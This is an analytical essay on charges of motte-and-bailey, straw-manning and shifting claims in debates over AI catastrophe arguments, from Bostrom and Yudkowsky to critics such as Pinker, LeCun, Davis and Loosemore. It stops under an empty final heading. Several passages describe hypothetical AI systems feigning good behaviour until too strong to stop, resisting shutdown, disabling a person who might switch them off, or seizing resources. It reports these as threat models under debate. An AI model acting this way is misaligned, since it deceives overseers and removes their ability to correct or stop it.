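# Motte-and-bailey and moving-target accusations in disputes over AI risk arguments

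## What do the accusations say, and which claims about AI risk do they concern?

Arguments for catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence hold that AI systems could one day escape human control and then kill humanity or permanently disempower it. These arguments reached a wide readership with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and part of the dispute since then has been about how people argue. Critics say that proponents defend a modest claim when challenged but promote a dramatic one the rest of the time, while proponents say that critics attack claims nobody made. Critics also accuse proponents of substituting new reasons when the old ones failed, and proponents accuse critics of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it.

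The best-known proponents are Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford when he wrote the book, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They differ considerably on how likely the catastrophe is. Prominent critics who think the fear is misconceived include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Other critics, such as Ben Garfinkel, who worked at Bostrom's institute, take the danger seriously but find fault with the classic arguments for it. Campaign groups and company executives present the arguments to governments and the public, usually in shorter form.

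### Bostrom's argument and the scale of claims

Bostrom begins with superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He argues that the first such system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and so be in a position to shape the future. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be benevolent. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Together, these theses suggest that a superintelligent machine could easily have goals that give no weight to people, and would probably have reason to keep acquiring resources, including the ones people live on. The remedy would be alignment, which means getting an AI system to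 pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Bostrom thinks this looks difficult, and he doubts that testing could confirm success, since a machine with bad goals has reason to behave well until it is too strong to stop (he calls this the treacherous turn). Much of the urgency comes from the assumption that AI capability will jump suddenly rather than grow gradually (the discontinuity assumption). A sudden jump would leave little time to learn from smaller failures, and Bostrom writes in his preface, "It also looks like we will only get one chance."

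People who accept parts of this argument can still assert very different things. Four claims, in rising order of strength, cover most of what the parties dispute:

1. AI could cause a catastrophe (the possibility claim).
2. The chance is large enough to act on (the serious-chance claim).
3. Catastrophe is the likely default, the thing to expect unless people do something to prevent it (the default claim).
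4. Extinction is near certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods (the near-certainty claim).

The order is approximate. The near-certainty claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence, so a person who expects that to take centuries could accept the claim and still think the overall danger small. Bostrom says explicitly that his argument does not require a breakthrough to be close. What counts as "large enough to act on" also depends on the action. A one per cent chance might easily justify paying for research but fall far short of justifying a worldwide ban.

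In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that once an unfriendly superintelligence exists, "Our fate would be sealed." But a page later he writes that many of the book's points are probably wrong, and that he has placed every "might" and "probably" deliberately. He rejects outright the view that people can safely ignore superintelligence for the time being, which commits him to the serious-chance claim. He is more careful about the default claim, which he discusses in a chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?". An argument map at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, gives his thesis as "a plausible default outcome", which falls somewhere between the two claims. The map also defines existential catastrophe as the extinction of human civilisation, while Bostrom's own definition is wider and includes any permanent and drastic loss of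 humanity's future potential. So even a careful summary can make a claim more specific than its author did, well before hedge drift (the loss of a claim's caveats as other people repeat it) begins.

The near-certainty claim belongs to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book title states it bluntly. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the book's website, gives the orthogonality thesis, that a superintelligence could "in principle" pursue any ultimate goal. It then adds that, in practice, systems built with current methods can end up with an enormous variety of goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape. Getting from "could in principle" to "near certain" requires a premise like this about how engineers actually build these systems, and a critic can accept the orthogonality thesis without accepting that premise.

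Policy demands need a separate scale, which runs from funding alignment research, through compulsory testing and reporting, to a pause in training the most capable systems and then an enforced international ban on superintelligence. A person's place on one scale does not determine their place on the other. Someone who thinks extinction is near certain may ask only for research money because a ban looks hopeless. Another person may hold only the serious-chance claim but want a pause because the stakes are so high. To judge an accusation of switching, a reader therefore has to find the operative version of the argument, meaning the one that actually supports the conclusion or policy its advocate is urging. Suppose a speaker defends the possibility claim and the audience accepts it, but the policy makes sense only on the default claim. The default claim is then the operative version.

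### Motte-and-bailey

The critics' main complaint takes its name from a criticism of postmodernist philosophy. Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, compared that philosophy to a medieval motte-and-bailey castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, dark and dank but easy to defend. The bailey is the land around it, which is worth having but has little more than a ditch to protect it. The defenders live in the bailey, retreat to the tower when attackers press hard, and return when the attackers give up. In an argument, the bailey is the bold claim that people want others to accept but can hardly defend, and the motte is a similar claim that is easy to defend.

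One of Shackel's cases is the literary theorist Stanley Fish. The physicist Alan Sokal had published a hoax paper full of postmodernist doctrine, including the denial that the external world has properties independent of human beings. Fish responded that of course the world is real, and that sociologists of science mean only that people construct the vocabularies in which they describe it. Shackel counts this as a retreat to a trivial truth, though a sympathetic reader of Fish would count it as a correction of Sokal. To decide between these readings, one has to look at what the sociologists wrote before and after anyone objected.

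The accusation also requires that the person return to the bold claim after retreating from it. Someone who gives up a bold claim under criticism and stays with the weaker one has conceded a point, as people should in an argument. Someone who retreats, finds better evidence and returns with it has done nothing wrong either. Shackel was objecting to "systematic vacillation", in which someone relies on the bold claim but defends only the safe one when challenged. He thinks the diagnosis is "invariably fatal" to a doctrine. That seems too strong, since many respectable theories have a well-supported core surrounded by more speculative conjectures, which someone better equipped may be able to defend.

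Shackel applies the term "motte-and-bailey" to doctrines, by which he means single beliefs or whole bodies of belief. Many people call it a fallacy or a kind of strategic equivocation, but strictly it is neither. A fallacy is a defective argument, and a doctrine is not an argument, though a motte-and-bailey doctrine makes bad arguments easy to build (the crudest is "motte, therefore bailey"). Equivocation, a shift in the meaning of a word, is one way to set up such a doctrine. Shackel calls the sentences used for this Troll's Truisms: mildly ambiguous statements that make an exciting falsehood seem plausible because they can also be read as a trivial truth. Equivocation isn't required, however, because a speaker can move between two claims without changing the meaning of any word.

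If motte-and-bailey were a fallacy, a critic would need to find one person committing it in one argument, and proponents of the AI risk case could always answer that the modest claim and the dramatic one came from different people. That answer is weaker when the charge is about a doctrine, because believers who make the dramatic claim may be relying on colleagues who defend the modest one. It still has some force, because the critic has to show that these people profess the same doctrine. It is not obvious that Bostrom in 2014 and Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025 do, since they stated different degrees of confidence under their own names.

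The term spread beyond philosophy largely through the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, Alexander (2014) describes people who make a bold, controversial statement, retreat to an obvious one when challenged and insist that they meant it all along, then return to the bold one when the argument is over. In his sixth example, which is about AI, "singularitarians" predict with certainty that a singularity will come, because the word means only a time when technology has become unimaginably different. Everywhere else, he writes, they use it for an intelligence explosion, a specific scenario in which machine intelligence rapidly builds on itself, and which needs much more evidence.

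The example is fair about the word "singularity" but does not obviously fit Bostrom. In his opening chapter, he complains that people have used the word in "many disparate senses", drops it, and states that the intelligence explosion is the idea that interests him. Alexander recommends much the same remedy, replacing the disputed word with a description of what it refers to. This works less well on the scale of claims above, because a speaker can move from saying catastrophe "could" happen to saying it "probably will" without changing what "catastrophe" means. The reader has to ask how likely the speaker thinks catastrophe is, and under what conditions.

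### Straw men and their relatives

Alexander credits a friend with noticing that motte-and-bailey has an opposite. Someone using motte-and-bailey replaces a claim that is hard to defend with a safer one, whereas an unfair critic replaces an opponent's sound claim with one that is easier to attack. Two people who know both terms can therefore accuse each other indefinitely, and in disputes over AI risk they often do.

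Philosophers of argument distinguish several unfair ways to criticise an opposing view. An ordinary straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's claim, attacked in place of the real one. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, added the weak man, which does not require distorting an opponent's claim. As Ribeiro (2008) summarises it in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, the critic misrepresents the state of a whole debate by choosing a relatively weak opponent to answer. In a hollow man, the critic invents a silly position and attributes it to "some people" rather than to any real opponent.

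Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don’t Feed The Trolls*, illustrate the weak man with a dispute over local food. A defender gives several independent reasons for buying it: less fertiliser, less transport, support for local farms. The critic shows that the fuel savings from shorter transport are tiny, and declares the whole movement ludicrous. He may be perfectly right about the fuel. His mistake is to treat the demolition of one reason as the demolition of all of them. The AI versions are easy to construct:

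| Move | What the proponent's side has asserted | What the critic does |
|---|---|---|
| Straw man | The chance of catastrophe is large enough to act on | Refutes the claim that extinction is certain |
| Weak man | Several arguments, one of which requires a sudden jump in capability | Refutes the sudden jump and dismisses the rest |
| Hollow man | Nothing of the kind | Refutes what "some doomers think", naming nobody |

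Each of these moves is sometimes legitimate. Aikin and Casey point out that a bad argument may have many adherents, in which case someone should refute it. They place the fault in two further steps: using the easy victory to close the discussion early, and using it to portray the other side as too incompetent to deserve a hearing. A critic who takes on a popular but weak argument for AI risk, and says that this is what he has done, therefore does nothing wrong. Proponents who answer him with "serious people don't argue that" must also show that he claimed to have refuted the serious people before they have shown a straw man.

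### Moving targets and the counter-accusation

A moving target is a claim, prediction or test that someone changes after evidence or criticism arrives, without saying so. The accusation rests largely on this failure to disclose the change, since a person who announces a revision has openly changed their mind. Sceptics of AI can move targets as easily as believers. For example, a sceptic moves a target if he declares that no machine will ever pass a certain test and then, after a machine passes it, says the test never measured intelligence, without admitting that he has changed his position.

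Boudry's doctoral thesis on pseudoscience, *Here be Dragons* (2011), describes two ways to turn a theory into a moving target. Defenders can word the theory so loosely from the start that a range of outcomes will fit, as astrologers do. They can also make what Boudry calls a deflationary revision, where they take a theory that looked specific and exciting at first and shrink it into something trivial or uncheckable when it runs into trouble. For example, Jehovah's Witnesses expected the Second Coming in 1873–74, and when nothing visible happened, they argued that Christ had returned as an invisible spirit.

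A deflationary revision is only the retreat to a weaker claim. Boudry's example of the full cycle is the biochemist Michael Behe, a leading advocate of intelligent design. Behe defines an "irreducibly complex" system as one that stops working if it loses any part, and infers that natural selection could not have built it step by step. Biologists object that evolution often takes over parts that used to do another job. Boudry says Behe then retreats to the observation that some systems break when they lose a part, which nobody denies, and afterwards goes on using the concept as though it were still a problem for evolution.

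Boudry distinguishes defences brought in from outside to rescue a theory from defences built into the theory. The treacherous turn looks like a candidate for the second kind, because it gives believers a reason to discount a machine's good behaviour, which a sceptic would naturally offer as evidence. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that anyone has moved a target. Bostrom put the idea in his book from the start, and it follows from his premises about strategic agents. It also applies only to systems capable of such strategy, so evidence about how training shapes a machine's goals could still count against his argument. However, testing a machine's behaviour would be pointless if no amount of good conduct could ever lower a believer's estimate of the risk.

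In *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, the article behind Boudry's chapter, Boudry and Braeckman (2010) note that someone who switches between versions of a theory may also "exploit his own equivocations to accuse his critics of misrepresenting his position". This makes disputes over AI risk harder to judge, because the same complaint can be fair or part of the switching. Suppose a proponent protests, "I never said extinction was certain." If her earlier writings assert only that the chance is large enough to act on, the critic has attacked a straw man and she is right to complain. If they assert near certainty, and her next campaign letter does so again, her complaint is part of the switching. A critic's accusation of motte-and-bailey also has to be checked against what she wrote, since he may have invented the bailey himself and so attacked a hollow man.

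Well-meaning allies who strengthen an argument make it harder to tell whether its critics misrepresented it. Aikin and Casey use "iron man" for a version of an argument that someone has made stronger than its author did. Their political example is the Republican congressman Eric Cantor, who denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. Reagan had, and the interviewer, Lesley Stahl, was right about this. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that Reagan's changes, taken together, left tax rates much lower. This was a better claim than Cantor's, but a different one, and it made Stahl look as if she had missed the point. When a careful philosopher repairs a careless argument for AI risk, critics of the original can also seem to have missed the point. The repair may improve the argument, but it doesn't mean that they attacked a straw man. Aikin and Casey (2017),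 in *Straw man*, observe that detecting a misrepresentation requires knowing the correct representation. For AI risk arguments, that means checking what proponents had written by the time each critic replied.

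## Did early critics attack claims the AI risk case does not make?

Between 2014 and 2019, well-known critics did argue against the idea that AI would be malevolent, conscious or soon to arrive, and the case Bostrom and Yudkowsky had published did not depend on any of these. But most of these critics also disputed premises that the case does need, above all that highly capable systems will tend to have harmful goals. Proponents had grounds to complain about the misreadings, but pointing them out doesn't answer the rest of the criticism.

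Complaints that critics misrepresented the AI risk case began soon after Bostrom's book came out. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a favourable review, Brundage wrote that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas "abound". Testing this claim requires a list of the argument's premises, which Vold and Harris (2021) provide in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* after remarking that hardly anyone had laid out the structure explicitly. The premises are that it is possible to build an AI system with a decisive advantage over every other intelligence, that people may be unable to control such a system, and that the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence hold. Vold and Harris conclude that it is possible to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence.

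None of these premises is about hatred or consciousness. The conclusion is also weak, because it is only the possibility claim. To reach the default claim, a proponent has to add that the systems people build will probably have harmful goals and that nobody will correct them in time. Much of the serious criticism is about these two additions.

### Malice, consciousness and imminence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is the clearest example of a critic who attacked the idea of malicious AI. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, Brooks (2014) told readers not to worry about "malevolent AI" for the next few hundred years. He said such a machine would need a direct understanding of the world, dexterous hands or other tools, and a deep understanding of the humans it had to outwit. He called worrying about AI that is "intentionally evil to us" pure fear mongering.

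Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but has other uses for your atoms. Bostrom's examples in *Superintelligence* also involve no malice. In one, a machine ruins the world while trying to prove a mathematical conjecture. Even the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a hostile review of the book, told readers that the machine need not have any malicious intent.

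Brooks said he was responding to newspaper articles and to famous people "in tech but not AI", and answering them does not by itself misrepresent Bostrom. But his description of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as "worrying about evil AI" was a straw man, though a brief one. Separately, his claims about timing are hard to reconcile. He cites an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts did no better than laypeople, and concludes that no one knows when it will come, but then says it will most likely take centuries.

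Brooks also wrote that deep learning does not give a machine "intent" or any overarching goals. This objection is irrelevant if he meant that machines lack an inner life, but it is a good one if he meant that they will not pursue goals, because the argument depends on the assumption that they will. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini write in *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* that the argument does not assume consciousness or humanlike desires, but that the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence both assume AI systems will have goals of some kind. They cite the engineer Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that people can and should build advanced systems without goals.

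Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun focused on whether AI would desire power. Pinker complained that "AI dystopias project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, said there was no reason for AIs to have "self-preservation instincts, jealousy, etc." unless people built them in. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave humans a survival instinct and an urge to dominate, and that AI never had to evolve.

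The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell quoted Pinker and LeCun and replied to them in his book *Human Compatible*. In an article adapted from the book, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he says it doesn't matter whether engineers build in a wish to survive. A machine pursuing almost any objective will avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective if it is off. Bostrom's instrumental convergence is the same idea. Pinker and LeCun therefore refuted the claim that machines would have a survival instinct, when proponents had claimed that machines would try to survive as a means to their objectives.

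The critics had some excuse for thinking of psychology. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose 2008 paper is the usual source for the idea, called these tendencies "drives". He defined a drive technically, as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, but he also wrote that AIs without contrary goals were likely to behave "like human sociopaths" in pursuing resources.

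Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, attacked the claim that superintelligence is imminent. In *MIT Technology Review* in 2016, he argued that experts do not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity, citing his survey of fellows of the AAAI, a leading society of AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 people responded, or 41 per cent of those he asked. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5 per cent in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. Etzioni treated anything over 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so by his count 92.5 per cent of respondents agreed with him.

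Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Etzioni had not asked his survey respondents whether AI was a threat. Russell had taken part himself and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him as unworried, even though he was one of the most prominent people worried about AI. Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers about the danger, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Bostrom had also said explicitly that his argument did not require a breakthrough to be near.

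The straw man accusation is fair here. *MIT Technology Review* printed a response in which Etzioni agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He did not explain why a distant danger should count as no danger. His real objection seems to have been to the urgency, since he told *Inverse* that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a scale of 50 or 100 years. This is a good point about policy, because if superintelligence is a century away, the case for an emergency ban is much weaker, though there may still be a case for some research.

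In his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski (2016) describes a computer that runs a paperclip factory, "becomes sentient" and fills the universe with paperclips. He then describes one of Bostrom's takeover scenarios as the work of a program that has become sentient. The events in both stories would be the same without sentience. Cegłowski also invents a robot comedian that improves its jokes until humanity dies laughing, but he tells the audience that this is a caricature of Bostrom's argument.

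### Sudden takeoff and a single dominant system

Bostrom did write that machine intelligence would probably improve quickly once it reached the human level, and that the first superintelligence might gain control over everyone else, so critics who attacked these claims were responding to something he had said. Proponents could reply only that the critics had exaggerated the claims, or that the case for AI risk did not depend on them.

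Davis's review shows how hard it can be to decide whether a critic has exaggerated. He had read the book closely and thought its first three chapters very good. But Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, attributed four assumptions to Bostrom:

- Intelligence is a potentially infinite quantity that a single number can measure.
- A large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.
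- Great intelligence brings "virtual omnipotence".
- Making a machine intelligent is more or less easy, while giving it an ethical point of view is really hard.

Davis added that Bostrom never gives a probability of disaster, and said he was inferring a figure of at least one half from the book's tone.

Rob Bensinger replied for MIRI in 2015 in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He says, citing page numbers, that these claims are all stronger than Bostrom's. Bostrom describes his equations for the growth of intelligence as "intended for illustration only", says that growth would slow near the physical limits of computing, and mentions that one could replace the single number with a profile of many abilities. He never calls building an intelligent machine easy.

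Bensinger is mostly right about the wording. But Davis had predicted this reply. He wrote that Bostrom would surely call the single number a simplifying assumption, and he objected that the expectation of a fast takeoff depends on it. A disclaimer can't settle that objection, since authors often disclaim an idealisation and then rely on it anyway. Bensinger therefore also had to show that the conclusion holds without the single number, and he tried to do so with a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. In that version, if people build systems that are better at programming than they are, those systems should be able to build even better programmers, and if programming skill goes along with other reasoning skills, all of these skills will grow together. This doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, but it does assume that each improvement makes the next one easy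 enough to keep the process going. Bensinger lists the possibility of repeated stalling among the questions to settle.

Bensinger also exaggerated Davis a little. He objects that Bostrom never said intelligence could be infinite, but Davis explains in a footnote that he means a quantity limited only by things like the size of the universe. Bensinger also denies that Bostrom's machine is omnipotent, but Davis had written "virtual omnipotence". This exchange, which was one of the better ones, is therefore not a pure case of critics misreading and proponents reading accurately. Another reader wrote in *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* that Davis "doesn't significantly misrepresent" his target.

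Davis and Bensinger also disagreed about substance. Davis pointed out that elephants have much bigger brains than mice without having overwhelming power over them, and that running a machine faster only saves time. Bensinger replied that saving time is exactly what Bostrom worries about. If a machine thought a million times faster than a scientist, it could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. But he added in a note that a discovery might require someone to build a particle accelerator first, in which case the speed of thought would no longer be what limits progress. Neither of them had the evidence to show how often research is held up by thinking and how often by building and waiting.

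François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, rejected the takeoff altogether in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces a summary in which Chollet says that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that "our environment, not our brain" limits how intelligent people are. On this view, human intelligence lies largely in civilisation, so a single improved brain would not achieve much. Chollet also cited the No Free Lunch theorem, by which no method beats brute-force search on randomly chosen optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by this argument. His annoyance is reasonable, because the problems people care about are not random, and if the theorem applied to them, humans could be no better than insects at solving them.

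In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky calls recursive self-improvement (a system repeatedly redesigning itself to be smarter) "only one input" into the question of how fast capability grows. His example is Go, where programs had recently improved very fast without redesigning themselves. Chollet also complained that believers treat intelligence as a superpower, and Yudkowsky answered that human intelligence looks like one to a chimpanzee.

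The accusation of retreat doesn't fit Yudkowsky's "only one input" reply, because he goes on to defend self-improvement in it. The accusation could fit if he had used self-improvement as the whole argument whenever nobody objected. Whether or not Chollet's theorem is sound, he did not attack a straw man, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom did hold the claim he criticized.

Cegłowski's list of six premises also relies on the takeoff. He says that anyone who accepts all six must accept that disaster follows. The first four concern what is physically possible, such as the existence of thinking minds and room for faster hardware. The last two are that an artificial mind would run at the speed of a computer and that it would want to improve itself. He includes no premise that its goals would harm anyone. He discusses goals afterwards, but someone who heard only the list would think that a fast takeoff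 was almost the entire argument.

Later versions of the case can do without the takeoff, but they need extra premises, each with its own defence. Bales and colleagues treat rapid self-improvement and power-seeking as two separate arguments. They say AI could also gain power if capable systems become very numerous, since software is easy to copy, or if people hand over control because the systems are useful. Vold and Harris also report that a takeoff is no longer the only route under discussion. But if capability grows gradually, people will probably see smaller failures first and can learn from them. If there are many systems and none is dominant, a takeover requires either that they cooperate against humans or that people give away more control than they can take back. Davis and Chollet were therefore attacking an important part of the 2014 case, even though many proponents later relied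 on it less.

### Harmful goals and the pursuit of power

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore of Wells College directly attacked the claim about goals and, unlike most other critics, quoted the passages he was attacking. The nanny is a machine that is told to make people happy and puts them all on a drip. Loosemore finds the same idea in a passage by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, in which a superintelligence rewires human brains so that people are happiest sitting in jars.

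Loosemore says such predictions describe "almost unavoidable" behaviour. Muehlhauser wrote that the machine "could easily go awry" and "might" find the jars easier, so Loosemore overstates his claim. Loosemore has a better case against Omohundro, who wrote that a machine "will" resist being turned off, though only "without special precautions".

Loosemore's main argument concerns what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that a superintelligent machine would know that its knowledge is incomplete, that its reasoning contains errors and that its designers may have made mistakes. If those designers tell it that the drip is a terrible idea, this is strong evidence that something has gone wrong. A machine that goes ahead anyway must be treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they are not. Loosemore thinks this contradiction is so glaring that the machine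 would redesign itself to remove it.

But Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had not asserted the doctrine, and their scenarios don't depend on it. The machine can accept that it makes factual mistakes, and even that its designers gave it the wrong goal. That goal is a mistake by the designers' standards, and the machine will correct it only if the goal itself gives it a reason to. Loosemore's argument requires the machine to treat "this isn't what they meant" as an error in its own reasoning, and whether it does depends on its design.

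Loosemore's argument about checking is stronger. Yudkowsky had warned that a machine whose preferences tell it to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do this most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must consult the programmers before acting would rewire them before consulting them. He has changed the example, since a rule about asking first is different from a quantity to maximise. But his example shows that Yudkowsky's warning assumes a system that maximises something and treats every instruction as part of what it maximises. If engineers can build systems that obey a rule without treating it as part of something to maximise, the warning is much weaker. Whether they can is a question about design, and quoting from a book could not have settled it in 2014.

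Loosemore also accused his opponents of bait-and-switch, which is close to motte-and-bailey. A commenter on his essay told him that the scenarios were "merely illustrative", since there would be many ways to fail and ruling out a few exotic ones proves nothing about the others. This defence is fair if there are independent reasons to expect most goals that engineers might specify to go wrong. The scenarios can illustrate those reasons but can't replace them. Without such reasons, the critic can never win, because his opponents can call each disaster he refutes only an example.

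Cegłowski thought that intelligent beings would probably have complex motives, or no great ambitions at all. He gave the example of a roommate, his cleverest acquaintance, who spent his time playing *World of Warcraft*. The example questions whether AI systems will pursue their goals without limit, a premise that Bostrom asserted and the risk case needs. Matthew Graves addresses the same premise in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). He accepts that engineers may be able to design systems for limited tasks, but argues that they won't do so by default, because maximising is easier to specify than laziness and companies profit from more capable systems.

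One exchange between them looks more like a change of position. Cegłowski asks how people who can't build a secure webcam are supposed to program ethics into a superintelligence, when proponents say there will be only one chance. Graves replies that this is a good reason not to try, and that a sensible plan should avoid any need to get everything right the first time. Cegłowski had quoted the proponents correctly, since Bostrom wrote in his preface that there would probably be only one chance. Bostrom's and Graves's statements are compatible, because Bostrom was describing the problem and Graves was describing a way around it. But a listener could easily think that proponents had dropped the claim about one chance as soon as somebody objected to it.

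Pinker raised a separate objection, that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would deal with serious risks from AI before they did great harm. This matters because the default claim leaves open how likely people are to prevent the catastrophe. Russell replies that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out possible failures, and that Pinker is telling them to stop. He also lists Chernobyl, Fukushima and global warming as failures of that culture. His reply is effective against anyone who wants the warnings to end, but it only partly rebuts Pinker's forecast, because nuclear accidents did terrible damage without ending civilisation, and engineers learned from them. Proponents of the risk case think people would not get a second attempt with superintelligence, so the dispute returns to the question of takeoff.

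In 2019, LeCun and Russell got closer to the real disagreement in a public Facebook exchange about power-seeking. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby will switch it off with some small probability *p*, and the robot has a button that disables this person without losing any reward. The robot succeeds with probability 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and with probability 1 if it presses it, so pressing the button is the best policy for any *p* above zero, even if the robot has no survival instinct.

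LeCun answered that only someone remarkably stupid would give so powerful a machine such a bare objective without any safeguards. In saying this, he granted that a machine can seek to avoid shutdown without having an instinct for it. He also pointed to a possibility that Russell's example leaves open, that a large enough penalty for harming people would change the machine's best policy, at least for the harms the penalty covers. The remaining disagreement is about how many harms designers can foresee, and whether competition will leave them time to try. Russell calls giving machines a fixed objective the "standard model" of AI and wants engineers to replace it. He considers the risks "neither minimal nor insuperable", so he and LeCun may be closer than their tone suggests.

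### The paperclip dispute

The paperclip maximiser is probably the most famous example in the debate and the one most open to misunderstanding. Bostrom introduced it in 2003 in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, which a journal republished three years later (Bostrom, 2006). He says that a superintelligence might become unstoppably powerful, and that its designers would decide its original motivations. In the example, they have given it the top goal of making paperclips. It pursues that goal without misunderstanding anything, and turns first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

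In another version of the story, an owner asks for paperclips and the machine takes the order too literally. Pinker attacked this version in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argued that such scenarios refute themselves because they require a machine brilliant enough to rewire human brains yet so dim that it causes havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". In his view, working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made much the same objection in 2006 to Yudkowsky, who had imagined a machine that learns to value smiling faces from photographs and then covers the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard asked how a machine could be clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

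The standard reply is that a machine can understand what people want without being motivated to do it. Bensinger made this reply to an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013). For example, one part of a machine could predict what would happen if the machine carried out a plan, while another part scored each predicted outcome by the number of paperclips.

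1. The owner says, "Make some paperclips." The machine correctly predicts that he wants a few boxes and would be horrified by anything more.
2. It compares two plans. Filling the boxes and stopping yields a few thousand paperclips, while converting the planet yields vastly more.
3. It chooses the planet, because that plan has the higher score. The owner's horror matters only because he might reach for the off switch.
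4. Engineers now make the machine more intelligent. It predicts the owner's horror more accurately and gets better at avoiding the switch, but the scores stay the same.

Yudkowsky's smiley-face example works the same way. The error is in the scoring component, which learned from photographs and gives a tiny smiley face the highest score. The rest of the machine may have an accurate model of what a human being is.

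Russell offered a more general explanation in *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014). If a system optimises something that depends on *n* variables, but its objective mentions only *k* < *n* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values because doing so gains a little on the ones that count. The result can be terrible if people care about one of the neglected variables. For example, a machine told only to get a passenger to the airport as fast as possible has no reason to limit its speed on corners, even if it has full information about car sickness.

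This reply defeats Pinker's objection as he stated it. Intelligence lets a machine work out what people meant, but doesn't by itself make it want to comply. This fits Pinker's own claim, in the same book, that being smart is different from wanting something. He uses that distinction to deny that clever machines will want power, while Bostrom's point is that they won't want what humans want either. Bostrom had also answered the objection in *Superintelligence*, four years before Pinker's book. He imagines the programmers protesting that this is not what they meant, and replies that the AI may understand them very well, but that its goal is "not to do what the programmers meant when they wrote the code".

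Critics can answer that popular versions of the argument invited the misreading. Loosemore quotes Muehlhauser and his co-author Louie Helm, who compared a superintelligence to a "Golem Genie" and listed "Literalness" as one of its two defining properties. He also quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who wrote in the *New Yorker* about a genie that gives people what they asked for instead of what they truly desire. Russell used the genie and King Midas in *Of Myths and Moonshine*. Bales and colleagues still use Midas and the golem, and speak of a system whose "motives or understanding" differ slightly from ours. A genie that takes wishes literally sounds much like one that has misunderstood them. Pinker was therefore attacking a version that people really told, which makes his target a weak man more than a straw man. He was still wrong to present refuting that version as refuting the idea,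 since the better version had been in print since 2014.

The reply about motivation also doesn't answer a stronger objection. Davis argued that a machine good enough to manipulate people would need to understand their morality, and then asked why it would be technically difficult to make it follow that morality. He assumed that engineers could make the machine act on this understanding, not that it would do so automatically. He proposed choosing admirable people who are dead, so that the machine can't manipulate them, and instructing it not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

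Bensinger, replying for MIRI, argues that the order of events makes Davis's method hard. If engineers write the instruction before the machine is intelligent, they have to define "admirable people" and "disapprove" in code themselves. If they wait until it is intelligent enough to understand the words, they need some reason to trust it, which means they must already have solved part of the problem. Davis concedes that his method is impossible until someone builds a machine with very powerful understanding, but says the same of every solution in Bostrom's book.

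This seems to be the most important disagreement in the exchange, and it doesn't depend on anyone misreading anyone else. Bensinger's dilemma is strongest if machines become dangerous at about the same time as they come to understand human language and values. If they understand these things well while they are still weak, engineers have time to test Davis's method. That is one reason capable language models set off a new argument in 2023 about what MIRI had claimed.

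### Familiarity with the arguments, and later views

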